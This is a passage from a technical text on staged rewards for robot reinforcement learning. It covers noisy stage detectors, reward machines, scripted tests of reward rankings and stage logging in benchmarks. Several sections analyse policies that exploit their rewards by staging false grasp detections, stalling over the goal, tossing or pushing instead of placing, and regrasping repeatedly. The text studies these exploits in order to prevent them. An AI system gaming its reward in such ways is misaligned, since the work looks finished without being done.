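Missed detections, by contrast, harm a recomputed gate more than a latch. A latch stays on after one correct detection, so it still works if the detector misses a tenth of the steps in a long grasp, whereas a recomputed gate gives no reward at each missed step.

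Enforcing the order of stages partly protects against false alarms. If the place detector also has a false alarm rate of 0.5%, it reports a success in 63% of episodes in which nothing has happened. A reward machine without backward edges registers a false success only after false detections of a grasp, a lift and a placement, in that order. If errors are independent and equally likely for each event, this happens in 8% of episodes.

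The drawback is that if one event is persistently missed, the machine can't detect any later stage. If the camera angle hides each of the three events in 5% of attempts, the machine detects only 86% of successful attempts.

### When errors come in bursts

A minimum duration, the earlier remedy for flicker, seems to help here too. If errors are independent, requiring three positive readings in a row almost eliminates false latches. But consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so a shadow that looks like a grasp in one frame probably looks like one in the next. Suppose the detector is still wrong in 0.5% of steps, but its false alarms come in bursts of ten:

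| False alarms | Latch after one positive | Latch after three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% of episodes | 0.0025% |
| In bursts of ten steps | about 10% | about 10% |

Fewer episodes contain a burst of false positives, but any burst lasts long enough to pass the filter. To block it, the filter would have to require more than ten positives in a row, which would delay the detection of every real grasp by over half a second. A second camera at another angle may help more, because the same shadow is less likely to cause a false positive in both views.

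### Why training makes the errors more common

The 0.5% error rate also holds only while the robot's behaviour stays the same, and training changes that behaviour. Suppose false alarms occur only when the gripper hides the cube from the camera. An early policy hides the cube in 1% of steps, and the detector reports a grasp in half of them, which gives the overall rate of 0.5%. If the policy learns to stay in that pose, the false alarm rate rises to 50%. Under the maximum, the agent then earns an average of 0.225 per step, compared with 0.1 for waiting beside a visible cube.

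A misleading final pose can result from an ordinary mistake. In one of the T-shirt attempts, the robot had nearly finished folding when it crumpled the shirt, then put it in the corner anyway. SARM's score fell, but ReWiND gave the final scene a high score, presumably because a shirt in the corner usually means the task is complete. A policy trained on that score could learn to skip the folding.

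Designers therefore retrain the detector on the agent's own attempts. Kim and colleagues train an agent on the first version of REDS, collect its attempts, label them automatically, update the reward model, and repeat. For each stage, they find the lowest similarity score in successful demonstrations. If an attempt's score falls below that threshold at any step, the program marks the stage as failed and assigns all remaining steps to that stage. This saves manual annotation, but one blurred image could mislabel the rest of a good attempt.

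For SARM2, people spent two to three hours per task labelling about 100 attempts by the weakest policy. They marked each segment as fast progress, slow progress, adjustment or mistake. Annotators can also use these labels to encode a preference about how the robot works. They gave zero reward to segments where the robot held the whiteboard by an unstable lower bar, even though the board still got cleaner, and the trained policy stopped using that grip.

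The later rounds of practice used no new labels, so the detector could not adapt to behaviour that appeared after the first round. Success still kept rising over three rounds. This may be because training penalised large corrections to the original policy, which made the robot less likely to reach scenes that the detector scores wrongly.

### Reward machines with unreliable events

Instead of committing to one machine state, an agent can keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, illustrate this with an agent that has to find coffee in a grid of 108 cells and bring it to an office. Two cells have a coffee machine, and the coffee detector is right 99% of the time whether or not there is one. When it reports coffee, the probability that it is correct is

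0.99 · (2/108) / (0.99 · (2/108) + 0.01 · (106/108)) ≈ 0.65

The result is low because coffee is rare, and false alarms from the many empty cells make up a third of all reports. Grasps are also rare early in training. If the gripper holds the cube in 1% of steps, and a detector catches every grasp but falsely reports one in 0.5% of the other steps, only 67% of its reports are correct. Once the policy holds the cube half the time, 99.5% are correct.

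Li, Chen, Klassen and colleagues compared several ways of handling such reports in 2024, which Parac and colleagues describe:

| Method | How it handles uncertain events | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholding | Treats an event as certain if its probability is above 0.5 | One wrong report can move the machine |
| Independent belief updating | Updates the probability of each machine state after every report | Counts repeated errors as new evidence |
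| Learned belief | Trains a network with memory to estimate the machine state | Needs perfect event labels during training |
| Recurrent policy | Gives the policy its own memory and no machine state | Has to discover the task structure by itself |

Needing perfect labels is less of a problem for a robot that trains in a simulator, because the simulator can supply them. The network could then run on the real robot without labels.

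Parac and colleagues use independent belief updating and give the agent the expected reward. If a grasp is worth 1 and the agent has just become 65% sure of it, the agent receives 0.65. When the agent stays in place, however, its belief can rise without new information. Three identical coffee reports from the same cell take it from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. In the cube example, a gripper that hides the cube for three such steps would receive 0.96 of the grasp bonus. Belief tracking therefore reduces the effect of a single false detection, but not of several in a row. Parac and colleagues found that this overconfidence had little practical effect in their experiments with small grid worlds and moving coloured balls.

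Their method, Prob-IRM, also learns the machine. It samples ten plausible event sequences from each noisy attempt, gives more weight to those that occur often, and searches for a simple machine that explains the sequences with most of the total weight. They tested it with reports that were 100%, 90% or 80% likely to be right. At 100% and 90%, it did about as well as an agent with a correct hand-written machine. At 80%, it still solved most tasks but became less reliable when the agent had to visit four places in order. An older method that treated every report as correct worked without noise but did much worse with it.

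With 80% reliability, agents learned sequences of up to three places well, began to struggle with four and mostly failed with five. If each event has an 80% chance of being reported correctly, a sequence of three is reported without error 51% of the time and a sequence of five only 33%, so error-free examples of success become scarce.

Whether thresholding worked depended on the threshold value. When reports were 80% reliable, they passed a threshold of 0.7 and the agent learned the coffee task. No reports passed a threshold of 0.9, so the agent could not learn a machine.

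When all the detectors were noisy, the learned machine outperformed the hand-written one on the coffee task. The hand-written machine could jump straight from the start to success if the coffee and office detectors fired together, and small probabilities of this added up over an episode until it ended too early. The learned machine's belief in success grew more slowly.

Prob-IRM assumes that the agent receives an error-free signal of whether each attempt has ended in success or failure. On a real robot, a person watching would often have to provide that signal.

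## Testing a staged reward and the policy trained on it

A designer can test a reward before training by scoring attempts whose quality is already known, whether the stages come from a simulator or a camera. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied this test to nine published rewards for self-driving cars, comparing a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. The crash received a higher total under seven of the nine.

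For a manipulation task, the test has four steps:

1. Write a short control script for each of these behaviours: do nothing, hover over the goal, grasp and drop repeatedly, push the object to the goal, toss it, drop it after lifting, and complete the task.
2. Run the scripts in the simulator from the same starting positions, using the actual reward code.
3. Add up the rewards with the discount factor, time limit and termination rule that training will use.
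4. Check that completing the task ranks first, and look closely at anything that comes near it.

The driving comparison left out discounting. The discount factor matters for training because the ranking depends on the reward and the discount factor together, as Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*.

### Eight scripts under the maximum

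Suppose the cube task uses the max-over-stages reward with robosuite's gates, so that lifting and hovering are rewarded only while the gripper holds the cube. Each stage gives its maximum reward, a cube in flight gives no reward, and the discount factor is 0.99. The reach reward is close to zero until the gripper reaches the cube at step 40.

| Script | Episode runs for 200 steps | Success ends the episode |
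|---|---|---|
| Toss: grasp at 40, lift by 50, throw at 55, cube in the bin at 60 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Push: cube in the bin at 60 | 42.5 | 1.8 |
| **Complete: grasp at 40, lift by 50, over the bin at 70, release at 77, cube in the bin at 80** | **41.5** | **10.5** |
| Hover: the same until 70, then never let go | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| Grasp and drop: five steps holding, five steps open, repeated | 12.2 | 12.2 |
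| Drop after lifting: cube falls at 60 and stays beside the gripper | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Toss that misses the bin | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Completing the task doesn't rank first in either column. When the episode continues, the toss and the push score higher because they are faster. Requiring an earlier grasp rules out the push but not the toss, since the gripper held the cube before throwing it. Requiring the gripper to have held the cube over the bin rules out both.

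When success ends the episode, hovering earns three times as much reward as completing the task, and even repeated grasping and dropping earns more than completing it. The section on stalling covers the cause and the remedies.

If the algorithm adds an estimated future value when time runs out, the designer should score the scripts as if the episode never ended. In the version where the episode continues after success, this raises the score for hovering to 42.4 and for completing the task to 54.9, so completing still scores higher.

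Heavy discounting can make a wrong ranking hard to see. With the discount factor of 0.8 from the DrS experiments, and counting from the grasp, the hovering script scores 1.8318 and the completing script scores 1.8315. Counting from the arrival over the bin, where the two scripts diverge, they score 3.50 and 3.30. It is therefore better to compare scripts from the last step they share.

Averaging the reward over the length of an attempt is riskier. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) checks, without any training, that successful attempts outscore failed ones. It compares average reward per step so that the length of an attempt doesn't matter. Suppose success ends the cube episode with a bonus of 40. The completed attempt then averages 0.72 per step and the hovering one 0.52, so the reward passes the check. But the discounted total is 28.0 for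 the completed attempt and 33.0 for the hovering one, so an agent that maximises the discounted total will hover.

### Gambles and rankings

A toss is a gamble, and the break-even calculation from the section on stalling applies to it too. If p is the probability that the toss lands in the bin, tossing earns as much as careful placing when

p · 45.0 + (1 − p) · 3.7 = 41.5

This gives p = 0.91, so an arm whose tosses land in the bin more than 91% of the time earns more by tossing. The designer has to decide whether it is acceptable for the cube to land on the floor in up to one attempt in 11. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* applied the same test to the nine driving rewards. None of them, not even the two that had ranked the parked car above the crash, required a car to crash less often than a drunk teenage driver.

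Muslimani and colleagues turn such comparisons into a single score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of attempts, and the score measures how well the reward's rankings match the person's. Without ties, it is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1.

For the cube, suppose a person ranks the completed attempt above each of the seven others. In both columns of the table, five pairs agree with that ranking and two disagree, so both versions of the reward score (5 − 2)/7, or 0.43. But one version ranks two fast ways of getting the cube into the bin above the completed attempt, and the other does the same for attempts that never release the cube. The list of wrong pairs is more useful than the score because it shows this difference.

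In a study with 11 practitioners and a small test problem, the score raised the rate at which they picked rewards that trained good policies by 41%. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used the score to predict which racing agents a vision-language model would prefer after training, but the predictions were comfortably better than chance only with about 100 earlier preferences. Eight scripts can expose a mistake, but they can't establish which of two sensible rewards will train better or whether an agent will ever find the behaviour that ranks first.

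### Testing the stage tests

The scripts also test the stage indicators, which may be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. *HandsOn* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark for robot hands, applies a strict version of this check. Each task has a card that lists known shortcuts and states which data, such as object positions or images, count as evidence of completion apart from the program's own success flag.

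Before data collection starts, operators record at least 20 trial episodes, including successes, failures, timeouts and borderline cases. People review every episode, and the labels must agree with the independent evidence in at least 98% of cases. If the success flag later turns on when the task isn't complete, the team quarantines the task until the checker has been repaired and retested. After any change to the checker, the team reruns a fixed set of normal, failing, borderline and previously misjudged cases. A designer can likewise keep the scripts for the cube task as a regression test and rerun them whenever a threshold changes.

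### Recording the stage at every step

The success rate shows little about how a trained policy behaves. In *RoboEval*, Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025) measured collisions, slips, smoothness and other qualities of policies for two-armed robots on eight tasks. The policy with the highest success rate on a task was also best on these other measures in only 34 of 104 comparisons.

For a staged reward, the most useful record is the raw stage at every step, recomputed from the current state without latches or smoothing. The program should also save the five test results, the reward, the gripper's opening, the cube's position and any latch or machine state. Three quantities follow from the stage record:

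- Time in a stage is the number of steps with that stage number, divided by 20 to get seconds.
- Entries are the steps on which the stage number is k and the one before was not. Re-entries are all entries after the first.
- The transition table counts, for every pair of neighbouring steps with different stage numbers, which stage came before and which came after.

The following five attempts are invented. The stage number is that of the highest true test, and 2×10 means ten steps in stage 2.

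| Attempt | Stage record | Entries into grasp | Cube in the bin at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0×38, 1×2, 2×10, 3×20, 4×7, 0×3, 5×120 | 1 | yes |
| B | 0×38, 1×2, 2×10, 3×20, 4×130 | 1 | no |
| C | 0×38, 1×2, then 2×5 and 1×5 sixteen times | 16 | no |
| D | 0×38, 1×19, 0×3, 5×140 | 0 | yes |
| E | 0×38, 1×2, 2×3, 1×1, 2×3, 1×1, 2×2, 3×20, 4×7, 0×3, 5×120 | 3 | yes |

Attempt A is clean, but its stage number still falls to 0 for three steps after the release, so a drop to 0 isn't a fault in itself.

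B stalls over the bin, where the arm spends 130 of 200 steps without ever leaving that stage. A single attempt like this could come from a slow policy that ran out of time, so it is worth running a few episodes with a longer limit.

C enters the grasp stage 16 times. To test whether the reward encourages this, the designer can edit the attempt as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour and then compare the two totals, which is another check from *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Here the edited attempt keeps hold of the cube. If the reward is an entry bonus for each grasp, the original attempt earns more, so the repeated grasping is a reward cycle. Under the maximum, the edited attempt earns more, and a slippery grip or too little training is a more likely explanation.

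D skips the grasp, the lift and the hover, because the arm pushed the cube over the edge.

The grasp test in E flickers. E also re-enters the grasp stage, but each gap lasts one step, compared with five in C. The saved gripper opening and cube position should confirm that nothing moved during the gaps.

Adding up the transitions of all five attempts gives this table:

| From | To 0 | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | To 5 |
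|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | – | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1: reach | 1 | – | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: grasp | 0 | 18 | – | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: lift | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 3 | 0 |
| 4: hover | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 5: place | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The table clearly shows the 18 moves from grasp back to reach, but it can't on its own separate the 16 real releases from the two flickers. Skipping is harder to spot. The table shows no jump from reach to place, because the pushed cube passes through stage 0 as it falls, just like a released one. The only sign of skipping is that three cubes arrived in the bin although only two attempts left the hover stage. In a larger sample, a cube dropped from the hover could cancel that difference. Listing the stages that came before the placement in each successful attempt is a reliable way to check for skipping.

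### DuoBench: a stage count that never falls

Jülg, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *DuoBench*, built their evaluation on a different kind of stage record. The benchmark has eleven tasks for a robot with two arms, each divided into three to six stages. After every step, the stage number becomes

new stage = max(old stage, highest stage whose conditions all hold now)

The count works like a latch, so letting go of a finished object doesn't lower it. Jülg and colleagues derive several measures from it:

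- Mean progress is the average stage number divided by the number of the last stage. They plot it over time and also report its value at the end of the attempts.
- The stage-conditional pass rate is the share of attempts that reached stage k and went on to reach stage k + 1.
- The bottleneck stage is the one with the lowest pass rate.

A stage's pass rate is the fraction of attempts reaching that stage that complete it, so a difficult late stage has a low pass rate even if most attempts fail early. The success rate is the product of all the pass rates.

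They tested three policies trained by imitation, with 50 demonstrations per task and 300 simulated attempts for each policy and task. ACT learned each task separately, while the vision-language-action models π0.5 and X-VLA learned all the tasks together. These are the results of the most successful policy on six of the tasks:

| Task | Policy | Success | Mean final progress | Bottleneck | Pass rate |
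|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a pot to a stove | ACT | 54.0% | 0.70 | grasp both handles and lift | 0.55 |
| Pass a box through a gate | ACT | 42.7% | 0.49 | pick up the box | 0.59 |
| Hand over a cube | π0.5 | 13.0% | 0.28 | pick up the cube | 0.47 |
| Tilt a maze to roll a ball | ACT | 8.0% | 0.71 | guide the ball to the goal | 0.09 |
| Sort two cubes into bowls | π0.5 | 1.7% | 0.14 | pick up the second cube | 0.16 |
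| Hand over a peg and insert it | π0.5 | 1.3% | 0.36 | insert the peg | 0.04 |

The pot and maze tasks have almost the same mean progress, but their success rates are 54% and 8%. In the maze task, ACT usually gets most of the way and then fails at the last stage. In 17 of the 33 combinations of policy and task, the bottleneck was a stage that requires a new grasp.

Jülg and colleagues also ran four of the tasks on real robots, with 15 attempts per policy and a person judging the stages. The bottleneck was the same as in simulation in 9 of 12 combinations of task and policy. One exception was π0.5 on the cube handover, where its weakest stage was picking up the cube in simulation but the handover itself on the real robot. It succeeded in 40% of the real attempts. With 15 attempts, the 95% interval for that success rate runs from 20% to 64%, so small differences between real pass rates could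 be due to chance.

The DuoBench count ends at 5, 4, 2, 5 and 5 on the five invented attempts, so mean final progress is 21/25 = 0.84. Four of the five attempts get past the grasp, and three of those four get past the hover, so success is 0.8 · 0.75 = 0.6 and the hover is the bottleneck. The count correctly registers the stall in B and is unaffected by the flicker in E.

But a count that never falls hides oscillation. In attempt C, the count stays at 2 from the first grasp onwards, as it would for an arm that grasps the cube once and holds it still on the table. The formula also lets the count jump, so the push in attempt D raises it straight to 5 and counts as having passed the grasp, lift and hover stages. A designer who uses such a count should log the recomputed stage next to it.

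The ordered progress measure in the *HandsOn* benchmark does reveal skipping. It is the longest run of stages, starting from the first, that the policy completed in the right order, divided by the total number of stages. D would score 1/5 despite its success, which exposes the shortcut.

### Up and down before success

*StageWAM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of oscillation that a success rate does not show. Its policy predicts what the scene should look like at the next stage and uses that prediction to choose its actions. Across 50 simulated two-armed tasks, StageWAM succeeded in 90% of attempts, and Motus, the model it builds on, succeeded in 88%.

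In one attempt where both policies succeeded, a plot of the object's height shows Motus raising and lowering it repeatedly before finishing. StageWAM finished after a short sequence of actions. Each attempt counts as one success, and a stage count that never falls would record the lift once in each.

Average episode length barely shows the problem either. Successful attempts took 74.8 steps with StageWAM and 79.6 with Motus, a difference of 6%. Liu and colleagues see the example as evidence that predicting the next stage reduces unnecessary corrections, but they show only one such attempt, so it is unclear how often Motus does this. Both policies learned from demonstrations, so a reward cycle can't be the cause.

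Some evaluations count repeated attempts directly. *RoboChallenge* (2025) tests policies on real robots. It gives points for each stage, tracks retries and stops a test after more than four failed retries in a row. *HyperSim* (2026) reports success on the first try separately from success within three tries.

### Labelling attempts by their events

When there are thousands of attempts, a program has to sort the stage records. *ManiSkill-HAB* (Shukla, Tao and Su, 2024) did this for a simulated household robot whose policies were trained with hand-written dense rewards. The simulator turns each attempt into an ordered list of events. For picking up an object, the events are contact, grasped, dropped, success and excessive collisions. Collisions are excessive once the total collision force on the robot has passed 5,000 newtons.

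Fixed rules then give each attempt one label. An attempt whose only events are contact, grasped and success is a "straightforward success". If the robot drops the object on the way but still succeeds, the label is "winding success". For a bowl in the grocery task, 74.6% of training-scene attempts succeeded at some point, and 16.9% of all attempts were winding successes, so more than a fifth of the successes included a drop.

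The labels for placing show how much a success rate can combine. These are the results for the tidying task in the training scenes, using a separate policy for each of nine objects:

| What happened | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Released within 15 cm of the goal and stayed there | 26.8% |
| Dropped from further away but landed within 15 cm | 25.3% |
| Left the goal area at least once but ended there | 3.6% |
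| Succeeded, then left the goal area | 0.3% |
| Succeeded, then collided too hard | 9.8% |
| Reached the goal area, but the robot didn't let go | 3.6% |
| Other failures | 30.7% |

The first five rows add up to 65.8%, the share of attempts that succeeded at some point, but only the first three, which total 55.7%, count as successes at the end. Failing to let go is the typical sign of stalling. It was most common with a cracker box, at 7.6% of attempts. The label doesn't show why the robot held on, so the designer still has to check whether doing so earned more reward.

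A change in a single step is enough to trigger the event rules. If the grasp test briefly turns off and on again, the list gains a drop and a new grasp, and the rules label a clean attempt a winding success. A designer who uses these labels should first check how long the drops last.

Shukla and colleagues also used the labels to select demonstrations for new policies. One policy learned only from attempts that released the object near the goal, and another only from attempts that dropped it from further away. In the training scenes, the first succeeded in 45.7% of attempts and the second in 49.2%. The first placed objects about three times as often as it dropped them, while the second dropped them about twice as often as it placed them.
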